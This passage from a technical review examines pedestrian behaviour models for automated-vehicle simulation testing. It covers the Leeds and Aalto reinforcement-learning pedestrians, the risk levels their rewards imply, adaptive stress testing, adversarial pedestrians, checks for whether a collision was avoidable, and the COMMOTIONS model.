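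The follow-up model, described by Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, included cars that brake for the pedestrian. It also added looming aversion, a penalty that grows as the car's time to arrival shrinks. The researchers fitted the model to data from 20 people who each faced 14 approaching cars in virtual reality and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The table shows the difference between the simulated and human mean crossing times, averaged over the 14 situations.

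| Included in the model | Average difference from people |
|---|---|
| Neither noisy vision nor looming aversion | 2.90 s |
| Noisy vision | 1.30 s |
| Looming aversion | 0.94 s |
| Both | 0.34 s |

This is a good fit for a model with two adjustable values per person, although the researchers measured it on the same 280 trials they used to fit the model. A single pair of values for everyone fit almost as well, with a difference of 0.36 s. Human crossing times also varied more than simulated ones.

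Wang and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why noisy vision makes the pedestrian favour faster cars, but they suggest that estimates of time to arrival scatter more when the car is slow. Their Kalman filter may contribute to this because it starts with the same error in speed for every car. If that error is the standard deviation of the two speeds in the experiment, it is about 3.5 m/s, which is half the speed of the slower car and a quarter of the speed of the faster one. The preference for faster cars may come partly from this starting assumption rather than from the limits of human vision.

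In both of these models, the pedestrian decides to go only once and cannot reverse the decision. In *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior*, the Leeds group let the pedestrian choose a new walking speed at the start of each step and penalized the effort of changing speed. At 1.4 m/s, their formula gives a step length of 1.15 m, so each step lasts 0.82 s, during which the pedestrian cannot respond to the car.

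They compared this model with people who walked between two approaching cars in a large simulator. The human data contained 19 statistically significant effects, such as slower walking when the gap was longer. The full model reproduced 13 of them, a version without the limits on movement reproduced 4, and a version without noisy vision and looming aversion reproduced 5. But the fitted values did not always measure what their names suggest. They had expected noisier vision to explain why people crossed less often at night, but found no clear relation between the fitted noise and gap acceptance.

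In the most recent Leeds model, the driver also learns, and the pedestrian can look away from the car. The pedestrian's visual error grows with the angle between their gaze and the car. By the published formula, the error is about 8 times as large at 10° and 24 times as large at 30° as when the pedestrian looks straight at the car. The pedestrian still has little need to ration attention, because the model has no penalty for looking at the car and nothing else to watch.

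Wang and colleagues tested the model on 34 real encounters at a single-lane zebra crossing in Leeds. With limits on both vision and movement, the simulated road users were on average 2.87 m from the recorded positions, compared with 5.17 m without limits. According to Wang's thesis, the full model also performed best when the group separated the training data from the validation data. It still had a serious fault, because in encounters where the real car had gone first, the simulated pedestrian usually went first.

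None of the Leeds models covers a road with several lanes of traffic, where a pedestrian may find a gap in the near lane but not in the far one.

### A pedestrian for busy roads

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* extends the approach to roads with several lanes. It is by Ruofeng Wang of Aalto University in Finland, Patrick Ebel, Philipp Wintersberger and Antti Oulasvirta, who also worked on the first two Leeds models. The simulated pedestrian can reconsider throughout the crossing, within the limits below. The examples in the right-hand column are calculated from the published values.

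| Part of the model | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Field of view | The two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 m away | A car at 50 km/h comes into view 5 s before it arrives |
| Visual noise | Angular error of 0.1 | The distance error is 4 m at 10 m and 20 m at 30 m |
| Decision interval | 0.3 s | A car at 10 m/s moves 3 m between decisions |
| Motor delay | 0.35 s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 s | The same car moves another 3.5 m before the pedestrian's movement changes |
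| Actions | Stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s, step back at 2 m/s | Crossing two 3.5 m lanes takes 5.8 s at a walk and 2.3 s at a run |

The distance errors are based on the assumption that the team used the Leeds formula and measured the angle in radians. A single reading with an error of 20 m is nearly useless for a car 30 m away, so the pedestrian depends heavily on the Kalman filter. This filter also estimates acceleration, which lets the pedestrian notice braking. Unlike in the Leeds models, the policy's listed inputs do not include the uncertainty of these estimates. The pedestrian can still learn to be more careful about distant cars, because the error always grows with distance.

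If a car starts to brake at a random moment, the pedestrian's movement changes about half a second later on average, even when the filter detects the braking at once. The 70 m limit on sight may matter more, because a person who sees an empty two-lane road and starts walking needs 5.8 s to cross it, while a car just out of sight can arrive in 5 s. The pedestrian then has to run, stop or go back. People on a straight road can usually see further than 70 m, so some of the simulated emergencies may come from the short field of view.

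The policy also receives the elapsed time, the length of the crosswalk, the number of lanes, the pedestrian's current lane and speed, and the distances to the next lane and to the far side. It receives no information about traffic lights because the team wanted the pedestrian to decide from the cars' movement alone.

The team trained the pedestrian on one CARLA map with 35 to 45 vehicles, whose target speeds ranged from 20 to 50 km/h. Each episode started with the pedestrian at a randomly chosen crosswalk and ended with a successful crossing, a collision or a time limit of 60 s. The team switched off yielding, so no car slowed down for the pedestrian. Cars did slow down for red lights and other cars, so the pedestrian could learn that a braking car often stops.

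### How much risk the rewards allow

The team set the rewards by hand:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the far side | +40 |
| Collision | −120 |
| Each 0.1 s that passes | −0.02 |
| Coming within 3 m of a vehicle without a collision | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |
| Each 1% of the crosswalk completed | +0.05, up to +5 in total |

These numbers imply a price for safety. Suppose that the pedestrian can go now with a collision risk p, or wait 10 s and then cross safely. Without discounting, the choices are worth

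going: (1 − p) × 40 − p × 120 = 40 − 160p

waiting: 40 − 10 × 0.2 = 38

and they are equal when p is 2/160, or 1.25%. The best policy is to go whenever the risk is lower than that.

Discounting raises this limit, but the team did not state how often its discount factor of 0.99 applies. If it applies to each 0.3 s decision, a 10 s wait contains about 33 decisions, and a successful crossing afterwards counts for 28.6 points instead of 40. The discounted penalty for waiting removes another 1.7 points, so waiting is worth 26.9 points and the pedestrian accepts a risk of up to (40 − 26.9)/160, or about 8%. If the factor applies to each 0.1 s simulator step, as in the earlier calculation for a 5 s wait, the limit is about twice as high.

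| Time saved by going now | No discounting | 0.99 per 0.3 s | 0.99 per 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.6% | 4% | 10% |
| 10 s | 1.25% | 8% | 17% |
| 30 s | 4% | 18% | 25% |

This simplified calculation omits the time spent crossing and the smaller rewards, and it assumes that the later crossing is perfectly safe. The penalty for near misses would make the pedestrian more cautious than the table suggests, and the reward for progress would make it slightly bolder. The percentages are the highest risks worth taking, not predictions of how often collisions will happen, since many crossings involve much less risk. But they do show that a well-trained pedestrian with these rewards would accept risks that almost no real person would take to save 10 s.

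Wang confirmed that the size of the rewards affects behaviour by retraining each version of the 2024 Leeds model with nine combinations of crossing reward and time penalty. Raising the crossing reward from 20 to 100 points could make the pedestrian cross earlier and more aggressively, and it worsened the fit to the human data. Lowering it to 4 left the ranking of the versions unchanged. A very small time penalty sometimes made the pedestrian wait longer. The exact values therefore need little tuning within a moderate range, at least for reproducing when people start to cross.

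### Ten behaviours known from people

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* checked whether the simulated pedestrian behaves like people in ten respects before counting collisions. It examined some behaviours in 6,000 episodes of ordinary simulated traffic and tested the others in controlled situations, with 100 trials for impatience and 100 per condition for the rest. An odds ratio of 2 in the table means the odds of the behaviour double with each step from low to medium to high traffic density.

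| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Hesitates before stepping out | More often in dense traffic (odds ratio 11.7) |
| Becomes impatient | More pedestrians had accepted a repeated gap after a longer wait |
| Accepts longer time gaps more often | Same direction as in people |
| Accepts the same time gap more often if the car is faster | Same direction |
| Starts earlier if a yielding car approaches slowly | Same direction |
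| Starts earlier if a yielding car stops further away | Same direction |
| Turns back after stepping out | More often in dense traffic (2.8) |
| Runs or steps back from danger | Stepping back more often in dense traffic (2.3), running hardly more often (1.1) |
| Crosses in one go in light traffic | Less often as traffic gets denser |
| Crosses in stages in dense traffic | More often as traffic gets denser (2.3) |

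The results for gaps and yielding cars are the most convincing, because the team controlled the car's speed and distance and could compare the curves with those of the 20 people in the Leeds experiment. The curves agree in direction, but the exact crossing times differ. The team says its comparison with people is mainly qualitative. A tester who wants to know how many people would step out in front of a car 3 s away also needs the size of the effect.

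The evidence for impatience is weaker. The team presented the same gap repeatedly and plotted the share of trials in which the pedestrian had accepted it at least once. This cumulative share would rise even without impatience. A pedestrian who accepted each gap with a constant probability of 10% would have accepted at least one of five gaps in 41% of trials and at least one of ten in 65%. To demonstrate impatience, the team would have to show that the probability of accepting the next gap rises with waiting time. It may well rise, because the pedestrian knows how much time has passed and gets no reward for crossing after the 60 s limit, but this impatience would come from a deadline that most people at a kerb do not have.

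The results for traffic density have a similar weakness. The team defined density as the number of different vehicles that passed within 15 m of the crosswalk during an episode, with up to two counting as low and eight or more as high. Episodes last longer when the pedestrian hesitates, so more vehicles pass and the measured density rises. At least part of the link between dense traffic and hesitation must therefore come from the way the team counted. The same applies to turning back and crossing in stages, which also take time. Counting vehicles per minute would avoid the problem.

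The Aalto team argues that these behaviours emerge from the limits and rewards, without separate rules for each. This is largely true, although the designers supplied running and stepping back as two of the four actions, and the near-miss penalty directly rewards keeping away from cars. The Leeds group removed the limits on vision and movement one at a time to see which behaviours disappeared. The Aalto team has not done this yet, so it is unclear which of its assumptions the results depend on.

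### A collision in one of thirteen episodes

The team then ran 10,000 episodes in the same kind of traffic. The pedestrian reached the far side in 82.3% of them, failed to cross within 60 s in 10.2%, and collided with a vehicle in 7.5%. The CARLA walker collided with a vehicle in 23.3% of 2,000 runs under the same conditions. This clear improvement is plausible because the CARLA walker checks only for vehicles within a few metres and these cars did not yield. CARLA's traffic controller drove all the cars, so the figures do not measure how often an automated vehicle with its own driving software would hit either pedestrian.

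To test whether the policy depends on the map, the team moved the pedestrian to a map it had not trained on and continued training there.

| Map | Crossed | Did not cross | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| New map, no further training | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New map, after further training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

The policy transferred fairly well. Further training mainly taught the pedestrian to cross more often, and the collision rate stayed higher than on the original map. In another environment, where traffic was slower and sparser and cars yielded, collisions were already rare without further training. After training there, the pedestrian walked more steadily and ran or stepped back less. A tester can therefore adapt the pedestrian to local habits, but only by retraining it.

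Collisions happen in far fewer than 7.5% of real crossings. *Association between Roadway Intersection Characteristics and Pedestrian Crash Risk in Alameda County* (Schneider, Diogenes and colleagues, 2010) compared ten years of police reports with estimated numbers of crossings at 81 intersections in California. The rate ranged from 0.7 to 98 crashes per 10 million crossings at the 36 intersections with at least one reported crash, and the other 45 had no reported crashes. A rate of 7.5% is 750,000 per 10 million, more than 7,000 times the highest of these rates.

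The two situations differ because drivers in California often brake for pedestrians, and most of the intersections had traffic lights, which the simulated pedestrian could not see. The police also do not hear of every minor collision, and Schneider and colleagues estimated the number of crossings from two two-hour counts at each intersection. But even if braking and missing reports together removed 99 of every 100 collisions from the real count, the simulated rate would still be about 77 times the highest real one.

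The Leeds models have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the simulator study with walking effort, 0.2% of the human trials ended in a collision, compared with 2.7% for the full model and over 4% for a version without the limits on movement. Wang attributes the difference to simplifications in the study and randomness in the training, and warns that even the human rate does not reflect the rate of real crashes, which is much lower.

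The Aalto team concludes that its pedestrian is much closer to human data than the CARLA walker. Its collision rate is about a third of the walker's but still thousands of times the rate on real roads. The pedestrian can fairly be called human-like in how it adjusts to speed, gaps and braking, but not in how much danger it accepts. If driving software hits the pedestrian in a test, an engineer has to check whether a real person would have stepped out at that moment before blaming the software. The share of runs that end in a collision cannot be used to estimate how often the vehicle would hit real people.

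Changing the rewards enough to fix this would be difficult. For the pedestrian to accept a collision risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 to save 10 s, the collision penalty would have to be about 200,000 points without discounting, or 1.3 million with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, if the reward for crossing is 40. The Leeds group kept rewards between −20 and +20 in its 2024 model so that extreme values would not disturb the training. The program would also need very many episodes to learn the difference between a risk of 1 in 100,000 and no risk, because collisions would hardly ever occur.

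## How test programs search for pedestrian behaviour that causes a collision

If simulated road users behave at random, a collision may take a very long time to occur. If the driving software collides in one encounter out of 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,000 random simulations of a commercial automated truck. In these simulations, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The runs took 26 hours and produced no collisions. At that pace, 300,000 runs would take more than five months. The absence of collisions in 2,000 runs is still compatible with a collision rate as high as 0.15%.

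Some test programs search for collisions using methods such as adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on aircraft collision avoidance systems. After 1,000 training runs with the same truck software, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

### The tester as decision maker

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a Markov decision process in which the tester's program, called the solver, chooses the actions. These actions set the values that would otherwise be random in the simulation.

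Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. At each time step, their solver chooses six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of their position and velocity. The simulator then moves the pedestrian, gives the distorted measurements to the driving software and moves the car. Since the solver sets every random quantity, an engineer can replay a collision exactly by repeating the same actions.

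The solver's reward depends on how the trial is going:

- collision: 0
- time runs out without a collision: −10,000 − 1,000 × (final distance between car and pedestrian)
- every other step: −log(1 + M)

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an action is. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. A trial that ends with the pedestrian 3 m from the car scores −13,000, whereas the collisions that Koren and colleagues report scored between −1.7 and −161. Any collision therefore scores far higher than a miss, and the small penalties at each step make the solver search for the collision that needs the least unusual behaviour. The distance term helps early in the search by giving higher scores to trials that bring the pedestrian near the car, even without a collision.

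Koren and colleagues compared Monte Carlo tree search with deep reinforcement learning. The tree search tries many sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further, without using the positions of the car and pedestrian. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that takes their relative position and velocity and outputs the mean of a distribution. The program then draws the next action from that distribution.

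### Three encounters at a crosswalk

The system under test was a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. It drove at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) and treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, but it ignored anyone who had not stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues state that this is not a safe model. They chose a car with a fault to show that their method finds faults.

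All the pedestrians initially walk towards the car's lane at 1.4 m/s. Distances in the table are measured from the centre of that lane, and a score closer to zero means less unusual behaviour.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
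| 2. One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| 3. Two pedestrians, 2 m away on the near side and 5 m on the far side | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needs, but this is true only of scenarios 1 and 3. In scenario 2, the share is 43%. They also multiplied the average length of a tree search by 100 to represent the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in scenario 2 found a collision after about 18,500 steps, so tree search may be quicker when a fault is easy to find. Its scores are lower partly because it leaves small measurement errors at every step. Without these errors, its scores would be −71, −15 and −104, still worse than those of reinforcement learning.

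The solver easily finds a collision in scenario 2 because of the timing. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the car's starting distance as 35 m, so without braking it reaches the crosswalk after 3.1 s. A pedestrian who starts 4 m away and keeps walking reaches the centre of the lane after 2.9 s. The solver hardly has to intervene, because the car ignores the pedestrian until they are in the road. In scenario 1, a pedestrian who kept walking would be out of the car's path before it arrived, so the solver has to send them into the road and turn them towards the car. In the collision found by tree search, the pedestrian nearly stops, then angles sharply into the car.

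Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collisions in scenarios 1 and 3, and say that these collisions do not help a designer improve the car. Only scenario 2 exposes a fault in the car, which they suggest fixing by having it look beyond the kerb. They attribute the unhelpful results to their own definition of success, which counted any collision.

Autoware, which is real driving software, had a similar problem in simulated tests reported in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). It avoided people at marked crosswalks but failed to recognise that others intended to cross elsewhere. In one failed case, the pedestrian started 14.7 m from the car.

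However, the Intelligent Driver Model collides easily. In the truck scenario, Warner and colleagues found that it collided in 40.1% of random runs, while the commercial software never did. Their later success with the commercial software is therefore better evidence that adaptive stress testing works on a capable system, although that study included no pedestrians and its solver controlled only sensor errors.

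### What "most likely failure" means

Adaptive stress testing aims to find the most likely failure, meaning the most probable sequence of events that ends in a collision. That probability comes from a model of how pedestrians normally behave. In the 2019 study, the model is a bell curve centred on zero acceleration, so on average the pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction. The curve is the same wherever the car is, so the method judges likelihood as if the pedestrian could not see the car.

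This makes normal caution look improbable. A person walking at 1.4 m/s who notices the car and stops in one second decelerates at 1.4 m/s². Even with the larger of the two published variances for acceleration, 0.1, that is 4.4 standard deviations from the mean and incurs a penalty of 1.7 points at every step, while walking on in front of the car incurs none. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution could depend on the vehicle's position and the pedestrian's attention, and leave a more realistic pedestrian model to future work.

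The penalty does not quite match the bell curve either. For example, the solver might change a pedestrian's speed in one violent step with M = 10, or spread the same change over ten steps with M = 1. The reward falls by 2.4 points for the single step and 6.9 for the ten small ones, so the solver scores higher with the single step. Under the bell curve, the logarithm of the probability falls by M²/2 at each step, a total of 50 for the single step and 5 for the ten small ones. The gradual change is therefore far more likely, and the collision with the best score need not be the most likely one. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer recommend a penalty proportional to the log-probability, which would remove this mismatch. Their own crosswalk example uses M itself as the penalty, which subtracts 10 points either way.

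They also argue that the probability of the most likely failure is a useful upper bound on the probability of any other failure. They add that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can settle on a local optimum. Even without these problems, the bound applies only to each exact sequence of events, and a thousand less likely sequences can together cause far more collisions than the most likely one.

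The truck experiment shows that a search can find a failure that is far from the most likely one. Warner and colleagues rewarded log-probability directly and compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on its own most dangerous samples.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
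| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing found many more collisions, but they were much less probable and mostly followed one pattern. The penalty for failing to cause a collision seems to be part of the reason. When Warner and colleagues raised the penalty from 500 to 10,000, the value used in the 2019 crosswalk study, the share of runs with a collision rose from 45% to 96%, but the average log-probability fell from −2,465 to −5,360.

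### Pedestrians built to collide

Adaptive stress testing penalises odd behaviour, but an adversarial pedestrian may be trained without such a penalty. *Suicidal Pedestrian* (Yang, 2023) used reinforcement learning to train a pedestrian in CARLA to run into the car. One version of the reward is for any collision, and another is for collisions at high speed. The pedestrian moves freely, and the tester can place it and the car anywhere on the map, although the thesis version of *Suicidal Pedestrian* limits how far apart they start. This produces more varied encounters than a scripted crossing.

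Yang used the pedestrian to test two driving systems that had learned from examples to drive directly from sensor data, and found errors in their decisions. Few training examples for such systems are likely to include a person who pursues the car, so some of the errors may reflect a gap in the training data more than a weakness at ordinary crossings.

Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023), in *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, trained a pedestrian to make the collision as severe as possible. The state contains the position, speed and direction of both the pedestrian and the car. Every 0.05 s, the pedestrian chooses a change of direction, while its speed stays at 2 m/s. With d as the distance between them in metres, the rewards are:

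- moving towards each other: 10/(1 + d)
- moving apart: −10/(1 + d) − 1
- collision: 10 × the change in the pedestrian's momentum

The car drives at 7 m/s and brakes only when the pedestrian is in the roadway and less than 10 m away. It needs 9.8 m to stop at the deceleration given in the text, 2.5 m/s², or 7 m at the 3.5 m/s² in the printed algorithm, so it can just stop for a person who steps out 10 m ahead. A pedestrian trained with a simpler reward of a fixed 3,000 points for a collision learned to stay on the pavement until the car was too close to stop. The momentum-seeking pedestrian did much the same, but in the last few steps it turned to meet the car head-on.

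The average change in momentum was 474 kg·m/s for the pedestrian with the more complex reward, 286 for the one with the simpler reward, and 376 for a social force pedestrian. The social force pedestrian collided only when an added force pushed it across the street.

Waiting on the pavement exposes a weakness in the car, which ignores a person at the roadside and then brakes gently. Braking at 7 m/s², it could stop from 7 m/s in 3.5 m. The pedestrian's final turn raises the closing speed by up to 2 m/s, from 7 to 9 m/s if the car has not slowed. This added severity comes from the pedestrian's own movement and reveals nothing about the car. Chen and colleagues plan to test more complicated driving software, which would show whether the agent can find less obvious faults.

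### A jaywalker with rules

The adversarial jaywalker that Golam Md Muktadir and Jim Whitehead published in 2022 looks more like the phase models described earlier. It combines social forces with a state machine of six phases: initialising, waiting, crossing, frozen, survival and finished. Muktadir (2024) reprints the design in *Generative Pedestrian Behavior Modeling for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Urban Roads*.

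In the frozen phase, the pedestrian stops briefly in a traffic lane, as someone might after dropping a bag or panicking. The survival phase begins when the gap to the car is close to the time needed to cross the lane. The pedestrian then either dashes forward or retreats the way they came. Muktadir and Whitehead argue that people in danger do one or the other, while an ordinary vehicle force can push simulated pedestrians in directions nobody would take.

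A tester can choose one of four risk levels. A normal pedestrian accepts gaps with probabilities taken from an earlier field study. A cautious one is 20% less likely to go, a risky one is twice as likely, and an extreme one never waits. All of them judge the gap to be 0.9 times its true length. This makes the gap seem shorter and the situation less risky, which is the opposite of the effect described in the text. With the published coefficients in the usual logistic formula, a normal pedestrian accepts half of all 7.3 s gaps, which seem to last 6.6 s. To make pedestrians overestimate the gap, a tester would have to set the factor above 1.

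The plan was to use reinforcement learning to search over the jaywalker's settings: which influences are active, how strong the forces are, and how risky each choice is. In adaptive stress testing, the solver steers the pedestrian at every step, whereas this search would pick a type of person and let the rules determine each step. That should rule out many absurd movements, such as a sudden turn into a passing car.

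The published results do not include a search for pedestrian behaviour that causes a collision. Muktadir and Whitehead ran the jaywalker 30 times in CARLA against a basic vehicle controller, with retreat as the only working survival response. In some runs, the jaywalker walked up to 20 m on a 12 m crossing because it turned back on the way. The results cover the pedestrian's path and speed but not the number of collisions, so they show awkward behaviour but do not reveal a fault in the car.

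### Collisions that no driver could avoid

The dispute over adversarial pedestrians is about what an engineer can learn from the collisions they cause. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example of a useless result. The team ran an unmodified search with two cars and two pedestrians, and counted any approach within 0.5 m as a failure. In all 25 failures, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

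*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a closed-road test of a generated scenario in which a pedestrian suddenly emerges from behind an obstruction. A real automated vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs (73.3%), even though the researchers had limited its speed. The result supports the use of adversarial agents because it shows that the danger was not an artefact of the simulator, but it leaves open whether a better driver would have reacted in time.

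Even a driver with perfect information cannot avoid some collisions. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) describes an expert program that reads the positions of all road users directly from CARLA. In one scenario, a pedestrian runs out in front of the car. The program brakes as soon as the pedestrian starts to move, but at 8 m/s it is already too late to avoid a collision. A collision in that scenario therefore doesn't show whether the software under test can detect pedestrians.

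A collision that is unavoidable once the pedestrian moves may still be partly due to the car's speed. The expert drove at up to twice the maximum speed of an earlier version, and the problem arose with the higher speed. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so the car might have avoided the collision if it had slowed down a few seconds earlier for a person at the kerb or for a parked van that could hide one. Whether the collision counts as avoidable depends on when the driver should have begun to react.

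### Checking for a way out

Corso and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing the reward in two ways. One change uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for how a vehicle should respond to danger. A collision counts only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the time. In most of the collisions this search found, the car had broken the rules in over a quarter of the time steps. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a person who walked out in front of it.

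These verdicts depend on the settings. The experiment assumed that a pedestrian can be relied on to slow down at only 0.05 g, or 0.49 m/s². Someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs 1.4²/(2 × 0.49) = 2 m to stop at that rate, so the car has to respond to anyone walking towards its path from within 2 m. At 0.2 g, the distance would be only 0.5 m. The rules cover only the car's response once danger exists, so a car that passed a waiting child at full speed would not be at fault under them as long as it braked hard when the child stepped out.

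The other change rewards the search for finding failures that differ from earlier ones. Of 25 failures, pedestrians caused 15 and the leading car caused four by braking too little near someone on the crosswalk. In the remaining six, the second car followed the first too closely. This reward alone uncovered real weaknesses, but an engineer would still have to discard the 15 failures that pedestrians caused.

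*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) labels each collision as avoidable or unavoidable, as a rough guide to whether it may help engineers analyse failures. The share of avoidable collisions was 39.8% with CARLA's traffic controller in one set-up, 80.3% with the same controller in another, and 84.1% with a learned driving system. The other road users were vehicles rather than pedestrians, but the range shows that a collision count alone is a poor guide to how many collisions were avoidable.

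Warner and colleagues classified four of the nine truck collisions from diffusion-based sampling as unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake harder than 7 m/s². But the required braking rises steeply as the gap closes, so if a truck simply fails to brake, it may also pass this limit just before impact, even if braking earlier would have prevented the collision. In these runs, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 s before the collision on average. A fairer test would calculate the required braking from the moment the danger became visible.

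*RiskStage* (2026) searches for an alternative manoeuvre by trying changes of speed and sideways position that begin after the adversarial vehicle has set off. It keeps the scenario only if one of these changes avoids every collision and stays on the road. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) instead retrains the program that generates the scenarios so that it more often leaves the tested vehicle at least one way to avoid a collision.

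A way to avoid a collision that is found in hindsight may be no use to a driver. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 7.1 m, but a driver who takes a second to react needs 17.1 m. If a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead, a program that already knows what will happen can stop in time, but that driver can't. In pedestrian tests, a check that the collision was avoidable therefore has to include a reaction time, and the tester has to decide whether to give the software as much time as a person. The check can also be too strict. *SaFeR* (2026) warns that overly conservative limits leave scenarios that are feasible but too easy.

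### Keeping the pedestrian plausible

Even when a collision is avoidable, the pedestrian's behaviour can be unrealistic. *Dynasto* (2026) addresses implausible adversaries with a reward that favours collisions resulting from believable driving. Its adversary is a car on a motorway, for which rules about safe distances already exist. There are no comparable rules for pedestrians, so researchers use recorded behaviour. *Generating Scenarios with Diverse Pedestrian Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Priisalu, Pirinen and colleagues, 2022) replaces hand-written pedestrian rules with learned models, and Wang and colleagues search for dangerous encounters with a human-like pedestrian.

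Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, trained models of a pedestrian and a vehicle on recordings of 336 real near misses, then let both continue learning in the CARLA simulator. When the time to collision falls below 5 s, the models take over and try to avoid the crash. The team generated 198,157 encounters this way, and people could not tell the evasive movements from real ones. The simulated pedestrians also yielded more often when the vehicle was closer or faster, as pedestrians do in real traffic.

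This pedestrian is far more believable than one that pursues the car, but it was trained to evade it. The vehicle in the generated encounters was also trained to behave like a human driver. To test other driving software, an engineer would have to replace that vehicle with one running the software, and the pedestrian might then meet manoeuvres that were in neither the recordings nor the training.

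## How the choice of pedestrian model changes the test result

When a search program causes a collision, engineers may learn about one fault in the driving software. To judge how the software handles pedestrians in general, they repeat a fixed scenario many times with different pedestrians and timings, record collisions, PET, hard braking and the time the car lost, and add up the results. They need several measures because a car can avoid collisions by stopping for everybody near the kerb, or avoid delay by never braking. They then compare the totals with limits they have set or with another driver's totals. All these figures depend on the pedestrian model, so the same software can pass with one model and fail with another.

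### Scoring a car against a human driver

Chen and colleagues developed an early version of this procedure in 2017. They fitted a mixture of ten normal distributions to the 2,973 encounters from the Ann Arbor buses. This gave the joint distribution of four quantities: the bus's distance, its speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, and the time between the bus or the pedestrian leaving the shared space and the other entering it. The simulation draws each pedestrian's walking speed from this distribution.

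The simulation runs every encounter twice with the same pedestrian, once with the strategy under test controlling the car and once with a simulated human driver whose speeds come from the same distribution. The car approaches at 5 m/s and is 30 m away when pedestrians start to arrive. In 50 pairs of runs, the car never hit a pedestrian under the tested strategy and took about 70% of the human driver's time on average. Chen and colleagues concluded that the strategy was more efficient than a human driver and safe under ideal conditions.

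The pedestrian model makes this result look better than it is. The Soft-Yield strategy brakes gently for just long enough for the car to reach the crossing as the pedestrian finishes it. The calculation assumes the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed, and the simulated pedestrians always do. On the simulation's 9 m crossing, a person who walks at 1.4 m/s but pauses for one second would still be 1.4 m from the far side when the car arrived. If the simulated pedestrians sometimes hesitated, some of the 50 safe passes could become near misses with the same driving software.

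The simulated human driver in the comparison is also unusual because it is based on recordings of buses near a busy transit centre. An ordinary motorist might have been faster. If no crash occurs in 50 runs, the true crash rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

### The COMMOTIONS pedestrian

To find out how much the pedestrian matters, researchers have to change the pedestrian and keep the rest of the test the same. A Leeds group did this in January 2026 with the CARLA walker and COMMOTIONS, the model that combines several psychological theories. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, built COMMOTIONS to reproduce five habits of real road users:

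- Drivers who do not intend to yield speed up.
- Drivers who yield brake harder than necessary and stop well short of the crossing.
- Pedestrians slow down before they cross in front of a car that is yielding.
- Pedestrians also slow down before they cross in front of a car that is not yielding.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a yielding car has stopped.

Markkula and colleagues began with a simple model and added one theory after another. They needed all of the following steps to reproduce the five habits:

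1. **Seeing the car.** The pedestrian gets noisy readings of the car's position, and a Kalman filter turns them into a range of likely positions and speeds. The pedestrian acts on one of these, drawn at random.
2. **Reading the driver.** The pedestrian estimates how likely the driver is to go first, using both the car's movement and what would suit the driver best. The estimate allows for the driver's reaction to the pedestrian's own next move.
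3. **Valuing the options.** For each possible change of walking speed, the pedestrian adds up the expected progress and effort of passing before the car and of passing after it.
4. **Deciding.** The pedestrian accumulates these values over time and changes speed only when one option beats carrying on by a set margin.

The pedestrian in this model, like the one in a Markov decision process, tries to maximise discounted reward. But the model has only two possible outcomes, going first and going second, and calculates their values with formulas, so it needs no training. Each simulated pedestrian has their own parameter values, and each encounter has its own random errors, so behaviour at the same kerb can vary between pedestrians and between one pedestrian's encounters.

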